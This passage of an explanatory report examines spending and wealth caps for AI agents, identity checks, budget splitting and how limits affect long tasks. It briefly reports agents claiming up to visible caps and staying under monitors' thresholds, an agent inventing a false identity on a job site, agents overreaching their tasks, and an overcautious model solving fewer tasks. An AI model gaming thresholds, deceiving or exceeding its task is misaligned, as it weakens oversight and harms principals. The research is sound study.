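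Loans between agents don't add to their combined wealth, since each loan is also another agent's debt. But they do let one agent exceed its cap. An agent at its $100 cap could lend $80 to another agent and then earn $80 from customers, so that it holds $100 again and is also owed $80. Loans to people do add to the agents' combined wealth, because the debtor is outside the agent economy.

Prepaid computing may be the most important item in the table. *ClawCoin* treats computing as the cost an agent must cover to keep existing, since an agent that can't pay for its language model can't do anything. Buying computing in advance counts as spending and lowers the agent's balance, but the agent is no less capable afterwards. The price of computing also affects what a balance is worth. At $2 an hour, $100 buys 50 hours of computing, and at $1 it buys 100. A fixed $100 cap would therefore allow agents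 to do more as computing became cheaper. *ClawCoin* would address this by tying the currency to a standard amount of computing work.

People who mainly fear what agents could do with the wealth they accumulate might prefer to cap computing instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses one such proposal, "Plan A", by Larsen and colleagues. Countries would agree to cap the production of robots and computing hardware, and companies would have to buy tradable permits before building any. The revenue would go to citizens as a dividend. This cap would be harder to evade than a limit on wallets, because companies would pay before building and the authorities would closely monitor the zones where building is allowed. However, a few owners could still hold most of the permitted machines.

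### What a cap on the whole agent economy would require

To close the gaps between wallets and between agents, the cap would have to apply to each principal. If a principal's agents have balances B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ across all their wallets, the rule would be

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ C.

With C at $100, a principal with 1,000 agents could hold no more through them than a principal with one.

Whoever enforces the cap has to know which agents belong to whom. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require every agent to have a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it can trade. This would include agents created by other agents, so an agent couldn't escape the cap by copying itself. But a person who sets up ten companies has ten more legal identities, so the enforcer would also have to trace who owns each company. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests proof of personhood, which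 shows that an account belongs to one unique human, for example through an iris scan. That would help with people who open many accounts, but companies can't be verified this way.

Providers would also need a shared total. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) shows how this can work inside a single system. It caps the tokens a group of agents can use. The software that runs the agents counts both the tokens already used and those that requests in progress may still use. Restarting or renaming an agent doesn't give it a new allowance. This works because one program controls every request.

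Money has no such central program. Wallet companies, banks and card issuers would have to report balances to a common register and check it before accepting a payment. They would also have to count payments in progress toward the cap, as a good spending ledger does, so that two payments arriving at once couldn't together exceed it.

Such a register would reveal a great deal about people's finances. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests addressing a similar problem with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent show, for instance, that it can afford a purchase without revealing its full budget. A wallet could use one to prove that its balance is below the cap, but not that the principal has no other wallet.

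Conversion limits can cap the total without looking inside wallets. *Response to "The digital pound"* (2023), a reply to the British consultation on a digital currency, argues that limits should apply when people receive or withdraw the currency, not to how much they hold. For example, a bank account could limit its owner's withdrawals minus deposits. Suppose agents had their own currency, and each of 100 principals could convert at most $100 more into it than they converted back. If nobody else could bring money in, the agents would never hold more than $10,000 together, though one agent might own all of it, as in the betting experiment.

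That maximum would be awkward for ordinary trade because human customers would need allowances too, and a customer who only buys would use up a $100 allowance and never get it back. Renewing the allowance every month would solve this, but then the total could grow by another $100 per customer each month, as it can under a period limit. A fixed maximum for the whole currency would prevent that growth, but agents would have to turn customers away whenever their wallets were full.

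This also depends on agents accepting only their own currency. If one popular seller also takes USDC, money can enter without passing through the exchange. No single actor controls permeability. A wallet company that adopted a strict cap by itself would probably lose its richest customers to a competitor, especially since companies already have commercial reasons to raise limits. A cap on the whole agent economy would therefore need a law or an agreement that covers nearly all of the large providers.

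### Visible caps, hidden caps and prices

Agents might also adapt to a cap. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will stay just below any fixed threshold and recommends that monitors use hidden thresholds that change.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared visible and hidden caps in an experiment where agents requested shares of a common resource. The caps limited requests, not wealth. Some agents that needed less than the cap requested exactly the cap. When the agents' goal was everyone's total welfare, they did this in 16 of 256 decisions with a visible cap and 2 of 256 with a hidden one. Adding an instruction to request only what they needed reduced the number of such requests to zero.

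For GPT-4.1 Mini with the same goal, the results were:

| Rule | Excess claims (ratio) | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Visible cap | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Visible cap and an instruction to request only what is needed | 0 | 0.93 |
| Hidden cap | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A price that rises with congestion | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Even the visible cap removed most of the excess, so the tendency to aim for the cap seems minor by comparison. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the data, and a more capable model might behave differently.

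Hiding a balance cap would be difficult anyway, because an agent would discover it the first time its wallet rejected an incoming payment. Hidden thresholds make more sense for deciding which agents to investigate. Given the good result for pricing, another option is to charge agents more as their holdings grow. This would resemble the tax on accumulation in *Distributional AGI Safety*, and a principal with a good reason to keep a large balance could still do so by paying the charge. But it would need the same identity checks as a cap, since a principal could otherwise avoid the charge by spreading the money over more agents.

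### Agents with no money of their own

Principals can avoid most of these difficulties by never letting an agent hold money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that businesses should give agents permission to spend but keep the money in the company's treasury until a payment is due. The software that checks the agent's identity, limits, counterparties and purpose then matters more than whether the payment travels by card, stablecoin or bank transfer.

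Under this arrangement, the 100 selling agents would hold nothing after 30 days, because their customers' payments would go directly to their principals. Agents that draw on cards would also hold nothing, since each purchase would move money from one principal's account to another's. The owners of the best agents would still get richer, but people would decide what to do with the money, and a spending limit would only have to control spending.

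Many existing products work roughly this way, including card tokens and Amazon's AgentCore payments. Coinbase's spend permissions and the deposits for voucher payments are exceptions because both take money out of the principal's account before a seller is paid.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that the law may need AI agents to have resources of their own. Tying an agent to a human owner doesn't help much if the owner lives abroad, has no money or is politically protected. The paper proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity that AI systems control and whose resources they depend on. An agent with goals needs resources such as computing to pursue them, so the threat of losing those resources would influence what it does. *Distributional AGI Safety* similarly suggests that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently.

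This argument is stronger for agents without a reachable owner than for a company's purchasing agent, because a court can already fine the company. But if resources are useful for almost any goal, as *How to Count AIs* maintains, an agent allowed to own them has a reason to acquire more. A bond of fixed size would partly avoid this problem. The principal could pay it into escrow, where the agent could lose the money through misconduct but could not spend it or add to it.

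## What do limits cost an agent on a long task?

A principal who keeps an agent on a tight budget gives something up too, because an agent that can't pay may not be able to finish its work. Suppose an agent has to prepare a report on 100 companies, and it buys a data file on each one at an average price of $1. Limits can hurt this task in four ways:

- The agent stops early. It runs out of money after 95 files, and the report lacks five companies.
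- The agent waits. A purchase needs approval, and the principal is asleep.
- The agent has money that it can't use. Its wallet holds $20, but the software has reserved all of it for payments whose outcome is unclear.
- The agent chooses badly to save money. It buys an outdated file for 40 cents instead of a current one for $2.

The last of these is the hardest to notice, because the agent finishes under budget and nothing in the payment records looks wrong.

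### Why long tasks suffer more

The more purchases a task requires, the more likely a limit is to interrupt it. If a ceiling, an expired credential or a missed approval blocks 1% of purchases at random, an agent has a 0.99^10 ≈ 90% chance of making ten purchases without interruption, but only a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of making 100.

A late stop can also waste more money. If the agent stops at the second file, its principal has lost about $1. If it stops at the 96th, it has spent about $95, all of it wasted if the report is useless without the last five companies. The loss depends on the task. Most people would take 95 company files over none, but a nonrefundable flight is worth very little without a hotel.

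Credentials can also expire partway through a task. The sample mandates in Google's payment protocol last an hour, so a five-hour task would need at least five, and someone would have to sign each one. A mandate that lasts all day avoids this, but it also gives a thief more time to use it.

Nobody knows at the start what a long task will cost. A search may fail and need repeating, or a file may refer to another file that costs extra. How much this uncertainty matters depends heavily on how the principal divides the money.

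### One budget of $110, or ten budgets of $11

Suppose the 100 prices are independent, with a mean of $1 and a standard deviation of $1. The total of n such purchases has a mean of n dollars and a standard deviation of √n dollars. For 100 purchases, the mean is $100 and the standard deviation is $10.

A shared budget of $110 is therefore one standard deviation above the expected total. Treating the total as normally distributed, the chance that it is enough is

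Φ((110 − 100) / 10) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable falls no more than z standard deviations above its mean.

Now suppose ten sub-agents buy ten files each, and each has its own budget of $11. One sub-agent's purchases have a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of √10 ≈ $3.16, so it stays within budget with probability

Φ((11 − 10) / 3.16) = Φ(0.316) ≈ 62%.

The report needs all ten to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.62^10, or about 1%.

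The principal commits $110 in both cases. With a shared budget, savings on cheap files can cover expensive ones, but when budgets are separate, $4 left over from one sub-agent can't cover a $2 shortfall in another. Getting back to 84% with separate budgets would take about $16.70 per sub-agent, or $167 in total.

A shared reserve recovers most of the loss. Each sub-agent gets a smaller allowance of its own, and any of them can draw on the reserve once its allowance is gone. The same normal approximation gives roughly these results:

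| Allowance for each sub-agent | Shared reserve | Chance that all ten finish | Most that one faulty sub-agent can spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $11 | None | 1% | $11 |
| $10 | $10 | 35% | $20 |
| $9 | $20 | 60% | $29 |
| $7 | $40 | 80% | $47 |
| None | $110 | 84% | $110 |

The $7 allowance looks like the best compromise. It gives up about four percentage points compared with full sharing, but it limits what a sub-agent stuck in a loop can waste to less than half of the money. Like any shared budget, the reserve needs a single ledger that sets money aside before each payment.

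Prices can't be negative, so a normal distribution is only an approximation. With an exponential distribution, which has many low prices and a few high ones, the chance of finishing the report with ten separate budgets is 1.6% instead of 1%. The assumption that prices vary independently matters more. If every seller raises its prices by 20% on the same day, the expected total is $120, and a shared budget of $110 won't be enough to finish the report.

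Assuming that purchase costs are independent also makes long tasks look easier to keep within budget than they are. Under that assumption, a budget 10% above the expected total is enough for 62% of tasks with ten purchases, 84% with 100, and 99.9% with 1,000. In practice, an early mistake can raise the cost of everything after it, as when an agent picks the wrong data supplier and has to buy all the files again.

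Some existing products split budgets this way. Anthropic's *Spend caps*, a training page for companies whose staff use its models, explains that a cap on a group applies to each member separately, not to a shared pool. An administrator can override the cap for someone with unusual needs, such as an analyst who runs a heavy job every month. This is easy to administer, but a member who runs out can't use a colleague's unused money.

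### One cent short

In *TokenBank*, Nexilume Research (2026) ran agents that had to pay for their own inference from a limited balance. TokenBank is a set of financial contracts for AI services, covering areas such as fundraising and compensation for failures. The agents used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and the amounts are in "experimental dollars" at prices the researchers chose.

In one study, agents handled ten customer service tasks for a simulated shop, each under seven conditions. The 70 cases ended like this:

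| Outcome | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Scored as a success | 1 |
| Scored as a failure | 22 |
| Stopped for lack of funds | 24 |
| Ended at a failure that the researchers injected | 20 |
| Reached a limit on the task's time or resources | 3 |

All 24 funding stops happened in the three conditions where money was tight, which had 30 cases between them. The limits clearly constrained the agents, but the study doesn't measure how much the principal lost as a result, because the agents would probably have failed most of the tasks anyway. In the four conditions with ample money, only one of the 18 scored cases was a success.

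To measure how much limits hurt an agent's performance, researchers need to run tasks the agent usually completes and vary how much money it has for them. A second *TokenBank* study used 12 simpler tasks, such as looking up an order or choosing a product, and each agent worked through all 12 on one continuous balance. Some agents had only their own money, while others received an extra 0.52, either with no obligation or in exchange for a share of their revenue. The researchers ran every combination five times, for 540 cases in total.

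| Starting balance | Tasks completed with own money | With free extra money | With extra money for a revenue share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0.54) | 0 of 12 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Baseline (1.07) | 10.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Ample (1.61) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Agents with the low balance of 0.535 completed no tasks. A task cost about 0.13 on average in earlier trials, so the balance should have paid for about four. But the software reserved money for the longest possible answer before it sent each request, and the typical reservation was about 12 times the actual charge. The smallest reservation on record was 0.546, about a cent more than the balance, so the agents could not send even their first request.

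The earnings from those four tasks might have paid for the rest, because the agents earned 0.26 for each success and received the money after every fourth task.

Reserving the worst-case cost makes a cap firm, which is why TrustBound holds $300 for an uncertain hotel payment. But a developer should compare the largest reservation with the whole budget before the task begins. Here, a lower limit on answer length would have shrunk the reservation and let the agents start.

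### Success under smaller budgets

Researchers have also varied the number of searches an agent can make. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. The agent could search the web and open pages, with a separate budget of calls for each. In some runs, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent after every step how many calls it had used and how many remained.

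| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Without the tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Cutting the budget by 90% lowered the agent's score by 2.3 percentage points, and telling it how much remained offset that loss. The agent with 100 calls used only about 14 searches on average. It often stopped because it judged its answer good enough or itself stuck. It had no information about how much of its budget was left, and a larger limit does little for an agent without that information.

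These differences are only a few percentage points, but they are larger than the variation between runs, which was around one point. The tracker also improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks at a budget of 100 calls.

Money budgets have larger effects. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 765 tasks that required paid tools. Each task came with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50. An agent that went over budget failed the task, however good its answer was.

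| What the agent had | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No price information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and its spending so far | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Enforced budget, three existing methods | 100% | 44.9–53.0% | 100% | 52.8–57.7% |
| Enforced budget and planning ahead | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

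About 82% of the tasks could be solved within the budget, so most of these agents could have done much better without a higher limit. GPT-5 nano is the clearest example of poor choices lowering results. Once it knew the prices, it seldom overspent, but it solved only 59% of the tasks that were solvable within the budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution.

The planning method INTENT checks each purchase against the rest of the agent's plan. A second model simulates the remaining steps, and the software divides each tool's price by the chance that the tool will give the agent what it needs. A 10-unit tool that works half the time therefore counts as 20 units, to allow for retries. If the plan doesn't fit the remaining budget, the software blocks the purchase and shows the agent why. Agents with INTENT used roughly twice as many tokens as agents with no budget control,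 and the money budget doesn't include the cost of those tokens.

The experiment doesn't show how many more tasks the agents would have solved without a limit, because overspending counted as failure. It does suggest that much of the apparent drop in performance under a limit comes from bad planning, which better models may avoid. The agents in Agent Money Benchmark, most of them newer, passed 93.8% of the tasks that tested buying within a budget.

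Developers can also design or train agents for tight budgets. *BAMAS* (2025), a method for building teams of agents to fit a cost budget, solved 82.6% of a set of short programming problems at 86% lower cost than a rival method that solved 82.2%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with the original and remaining budget included in every observation, and their habits carried over to budgets not used in training.

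How the software presents the budget may matter too. In an experiment in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a model has $10,000 for 500 questions, and the price of a web search varies. Some prompts give the number of searches left, while others leave the model to calculate it. At $40 a search, a model that has made 100 searches has (10,000 − 4,000) / 40 = 150 left. A developer may as well have ordinary software do this calculation.

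Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* gives an example of how a budget might change an agent's choices. Two agents had to earn money in a simulated internet. One learned that it had 10,000 tokens left, and the other that it had a million. The agent with 10,000 combined several actions into one call and dropped any plan it thought would take more tokens than it had. The agent with a million surveyed its options thoroughly and tried several. It also invented a false identity on a job site, which the other agent refused to do. Neither earned anything. Each agent was run only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

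### Agents notice too late that they are running out

An agent that could predict its costs could ask for more money or give up at the right time. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved puzzles, researched questions, repaired software and ran a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, time and storage space. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one and, after every step, asked the same model to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

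The models were too optimistic in all 20 combinations of model and environment. Their wrong estimates were more often too low than too high. On runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible over 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They became pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when little was left to save. Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at predicting the cost.

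Even these late warnings had some value. Stopping each run as soon as the model flagged it as impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have stopped a few runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good trade for routine work, but not when the agent has already spent $95 on a nearly finished report, so the software should ask a person before it abandons an expensive task.

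### Waiting for a person

If the principal has to approve each of the 100 files and takes two minutes each time, the agent spends three hours and 20 minutes waiting. If the principal goes to bed, a single request can hold up the agent until morning. ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval of every purchase, so it is a poor fit for this kind of task.

People pay less attention to approval requests when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that approves everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In another 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear to the user what it would do.

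An agent that waits for a person's approval may not get a careful check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes tried to do more than their task required. When asked on screen to allow such an action, participants approved it 40% to 67% of the time, depending on the permission system. Writing rules in advance didn't help. In the first sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on approving actions as they came up.

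These experiments involved general computer tasks, and people may be more careful with money. Still, requiring approval can delay a task without stopping bad purchases, because a tired reviewer may let them through. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes testing reviewers directly by inserting a proposal with a serious error, checking whether they catch it, and blocking it before it takes effect.

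Asking the principal for fewer, larger decisions would help with both problems. The agent could submit all 100 files as one list with a total of $104, and the principal could spend five minutes on it instead of three hours. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that connect a request to the agent's earlier actions and show their combined effect. The screen for a $2 file, for example, could show that it is the third file about the same company.

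### When the model's budget runs out first

An agent has a separate budget for running its language model. If that budget runs out, the agent stops, even if it has $60 left to spend on files. Inference made up most of the research spending in Agent Money Benchmark, so on some long tasks an agent may well reach this limit first.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the company's three standard tiers of business customers. A customer that reaches its cap can't use the models again until the first of the next month, unless it asks for a higher limit. If a customer reaches its cap on 20 November, its agent could be unable to work for over ten days, and most of the agent's payment credentials would probably have expired before it could resume.

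Unlike the ten separate budgets, these caps usually cover a whole organisation or project, so if one agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the month's allowance, every other agent under the cap stops as well. Developers can reduce this risk by setting smaller limits under the main one. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes budgets for each model, provider, user or team, which Cloudflare applies at a gateway between the agent and the model's provider.

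Providers also differ in how abruptly they stop an agent:

| Provider | What happens at the cap |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Requests fail until someone raises the limit or the month ends |
| Google | Requests can continue for about ten minutes, at the customer's expense |
| Netlify | Active agents stop, and new ones can't start |

The OpenAI details come from the company's *Spend limits*, which adds that a little extra use can get through before the limit takes effect. OpenAI says a task on its workplace plans may finish slightly over the limit. The ten-minute delay comes from Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A group of agents spending $3 a minute would overrun its limit by about $30 during that delay. Netlify's *Limit AI feature usage* (2026) covers agents that build and change websites. Stopping one of these agents suddenly could leave a change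 half made.

Letting an agent spend slightly more than its cap is probably worth the money if it lets the agent finish a step or save its work. Customers still have good reason to want caps. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026), Google introduced its project caps seven months after a billing error left some developers with bills of over $70,000 for services they never used.

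Caps can also fail by blocking requests before the limit is reached. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that Google had blocked their requests for more than eight days. The error message gave the monthly cap as the reason, but the customer had spent about $250 of an allowed $2,000. This is one person's account, but an agent blocked this way can't fix the problem itself, so developers of important agents should arrange access to a second model provider.

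### Adding money

In the 100-file example, a $110 budget is enough 84% of the time. If the principal keeps another $10 ready, the chance rises to Φ(2) ≈ 98%. This arrangement provides most of the benefit of a $120 budget without giving the agent $120 at the start, and the principal hears about the problem in the 16% of cases where the first $110 runs out.

When a top-up needs a person's approval, an agent that reaches its limit waits for a decision instead of ending the task. Anthropic, for example, lets employees request a higher limit, which an administrator approves or denies. An automatic top-up has the same effect as a higher limit. A sensible compromise is to approve one fixed top-up in advance and require a person to approve anything beyond it.

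An agent that earns money could also raise funds from investors. Under the revenue-right contracts in *TokenBank*, an investor supplied 0.52 in return for 10% of the agent's later revenue, and the platform took 1%. After inference costs, the operator was 1.06 better off when its own balance was low. It was 0.14 worse off at the baseline and 0.30 worse off when it already had ample money, because the extra funds then bought little or no extra work.

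The general condition is that revenue has to grow by enough to cover the share given away. If an operator keeps a fraction g of its revenue after costs and gives up a fraction s, its revenue has to grow by a factor of more than

g / (g − s).

Suppose an agent charges $1.50 for work that costs it $1, so that g is one third. If the investor and the platform together take 12% of revenue, revenue has to rise by 56% (0.333 / 0.213 ≈ 1.56) before the operator gains anything. Selling a share of revenue makes sense for an agent that turns away a lot of paying work, but not for one that is a few dollars short on one task.

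### Warnings and saved progress

A warning is useful only if it arrives while there is still money to redirect. OpenAI lets customers set alerts at chosen amounts below the cap, and an alert at 50% gives them more time to act than one at 90%. But spending half the budget is no cause for concern if the agent has done half the work, so a good warning has to compare spending with progress.

Ordinary software can do this. If the agent has spent C dollars on k of n purchases, a simple forecast of what it still needs is

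(C / k) × (n − k).

Suppose the agent has spent $62 of its $110 on the first 50 files. The forecast for the other 50 is also $62, but only $48 remains. The agent can now ask for a top-up or look for a cheaper supplier while half of the report is still to do. In the warehouse tests, Lin and colleagues found that a simple forecast of this kind was often competitive with the models' own predictions of total cost. Since the models' predictions also tend to be optimistic, it seems safer to have the software issue the warning.

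Saving the agent's progress reduces the waste when a limit stops it late in a task. When an agent reaches its cap, AI Agent Assembly, a tool for managing groups of agents, can either refuse further model calls until the limit resets or suspend the agent so that an operator can resume it later, according to the tool's documentation. A suspended agent that still has its 95 files and notes needs only about $5 to finish, compared with another $100 if it starts again.

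When a developer reaches a limit on Anthropic's gateway for its coding tool, the error message includes the time the limit resets and an instruction not to retry. A program can use this information to save its work and schedule a restart instead of repeating a request that can't succeed.

Saving the agent's progress is probably the best trade-off among the remedies, because it gives the agent no extra money, so a thief could take no more than before. It works less well when conditions change during the pause. For example, a flight price may have expired, or the agent may have to buy data again because it is out of date. The agent also has to check any payment that was in progress when it stopped.

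### Staged budgets and growing limits

A principal can release money in stages and check the work after each one. If the principal releases $27.50 for each of four 25-file stages, an agent that goes wrong at the start can lose only $27.50 before the first check.

However, dividing a budget among stages can split it too finely, just as dividing it among sub-agents can. Each stage has an expected cost of $25 and a standard deviation of $5, so it stays within its budget with probability Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%. If unspent money doesn't carry over, the agent completes all four stages without extra money only 0.69^4 ≈ 23% of the time. Letting unspent money carry over, or holding part of the budget in reserve, avoids much of this problem while keeping the checks.

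Limits could also rise as an agent builds up a record of good purchases. Reliable agents would then spend less time waiting, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that makes a bad purchase 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making 100 good ones in a row. A record of $1 purchases is little evidence of how the agent would handle a $500 one, and an attacker could behave well until the limit was high enough to make theft worthwhile.

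The record should count purchases where the price matched the quote, the goods arrived and the principal didn't complain, rather than approvals. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people who keep approving an agent's requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust the agent any more than before. A system that treated each approval as a sign of trust would raise limits fastest for the people who had stopped checking. The limit should also rise in small steps, perhaps from $1 to $2 after the first hundred good purchases, and fall back when the developer replaces the model, since the record covers only the old model's purchases.
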